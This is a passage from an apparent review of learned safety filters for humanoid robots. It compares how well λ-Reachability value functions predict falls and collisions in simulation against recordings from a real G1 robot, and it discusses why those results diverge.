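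Li then trained the filters further on recordings from a physical G1 before using them on that robot. This training can correct errors learned from the simulator, but it also changes the network, so the collision rates measured in simulation no longer describe the filter on the real robot.

Chen and colleagues come closer to scoring the same kind of value function in both settings. As the earlier table showed, their λ-Reachability networks missed far more of the coming failures on a real G1 than in simulation. On flat ground, for example, they missed 20.31% on the real robot and 0.21% in simulation. However, the two settings used different networks. The real robot had 29 joints instead of 37, and the researchers trained its networks longer and with additional loss terms. They also changed the margin, for instance by counting a ball within 30 cm as a hit.

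When people pushed the real robot, a network trained directly on the outcomes of simulated runs did only slightly better than λ-Reachability, so a better way of solving the safety equation probably would not have helped much. Differences between simulated and real motion, and noise in the real sensors, are more likely causes of the errors.

Simulation also did not reliably predict the best value of λ. For falls on flat ground, λ = 0.5 missed about 150 times as many dangerous states as λ = 0.99 in simulation, but slightly fewer on the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long look-ahead relies on predictable motion, which is rare in noisy sensor readings from a real robot. In the ball task, where motion capture tracked the ball's smooth path, λ = 0.99 kept its advantage.

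Chen and colleagues applied the learned value only to recordings, so their results measure how well it predicts failures, not how many failures a filter using it would have prevented. Derajić used learned safety functions to control real ground and aerial robots and reports better collision avoidance than with purely geometric or hand-designed methods, but that comparison tests the controller and the safety function together. One could isolate the effect of moving to a real robot by scoring the same network, with the same margin, on simulated and recorded runs that start in similar states and use the same controller.
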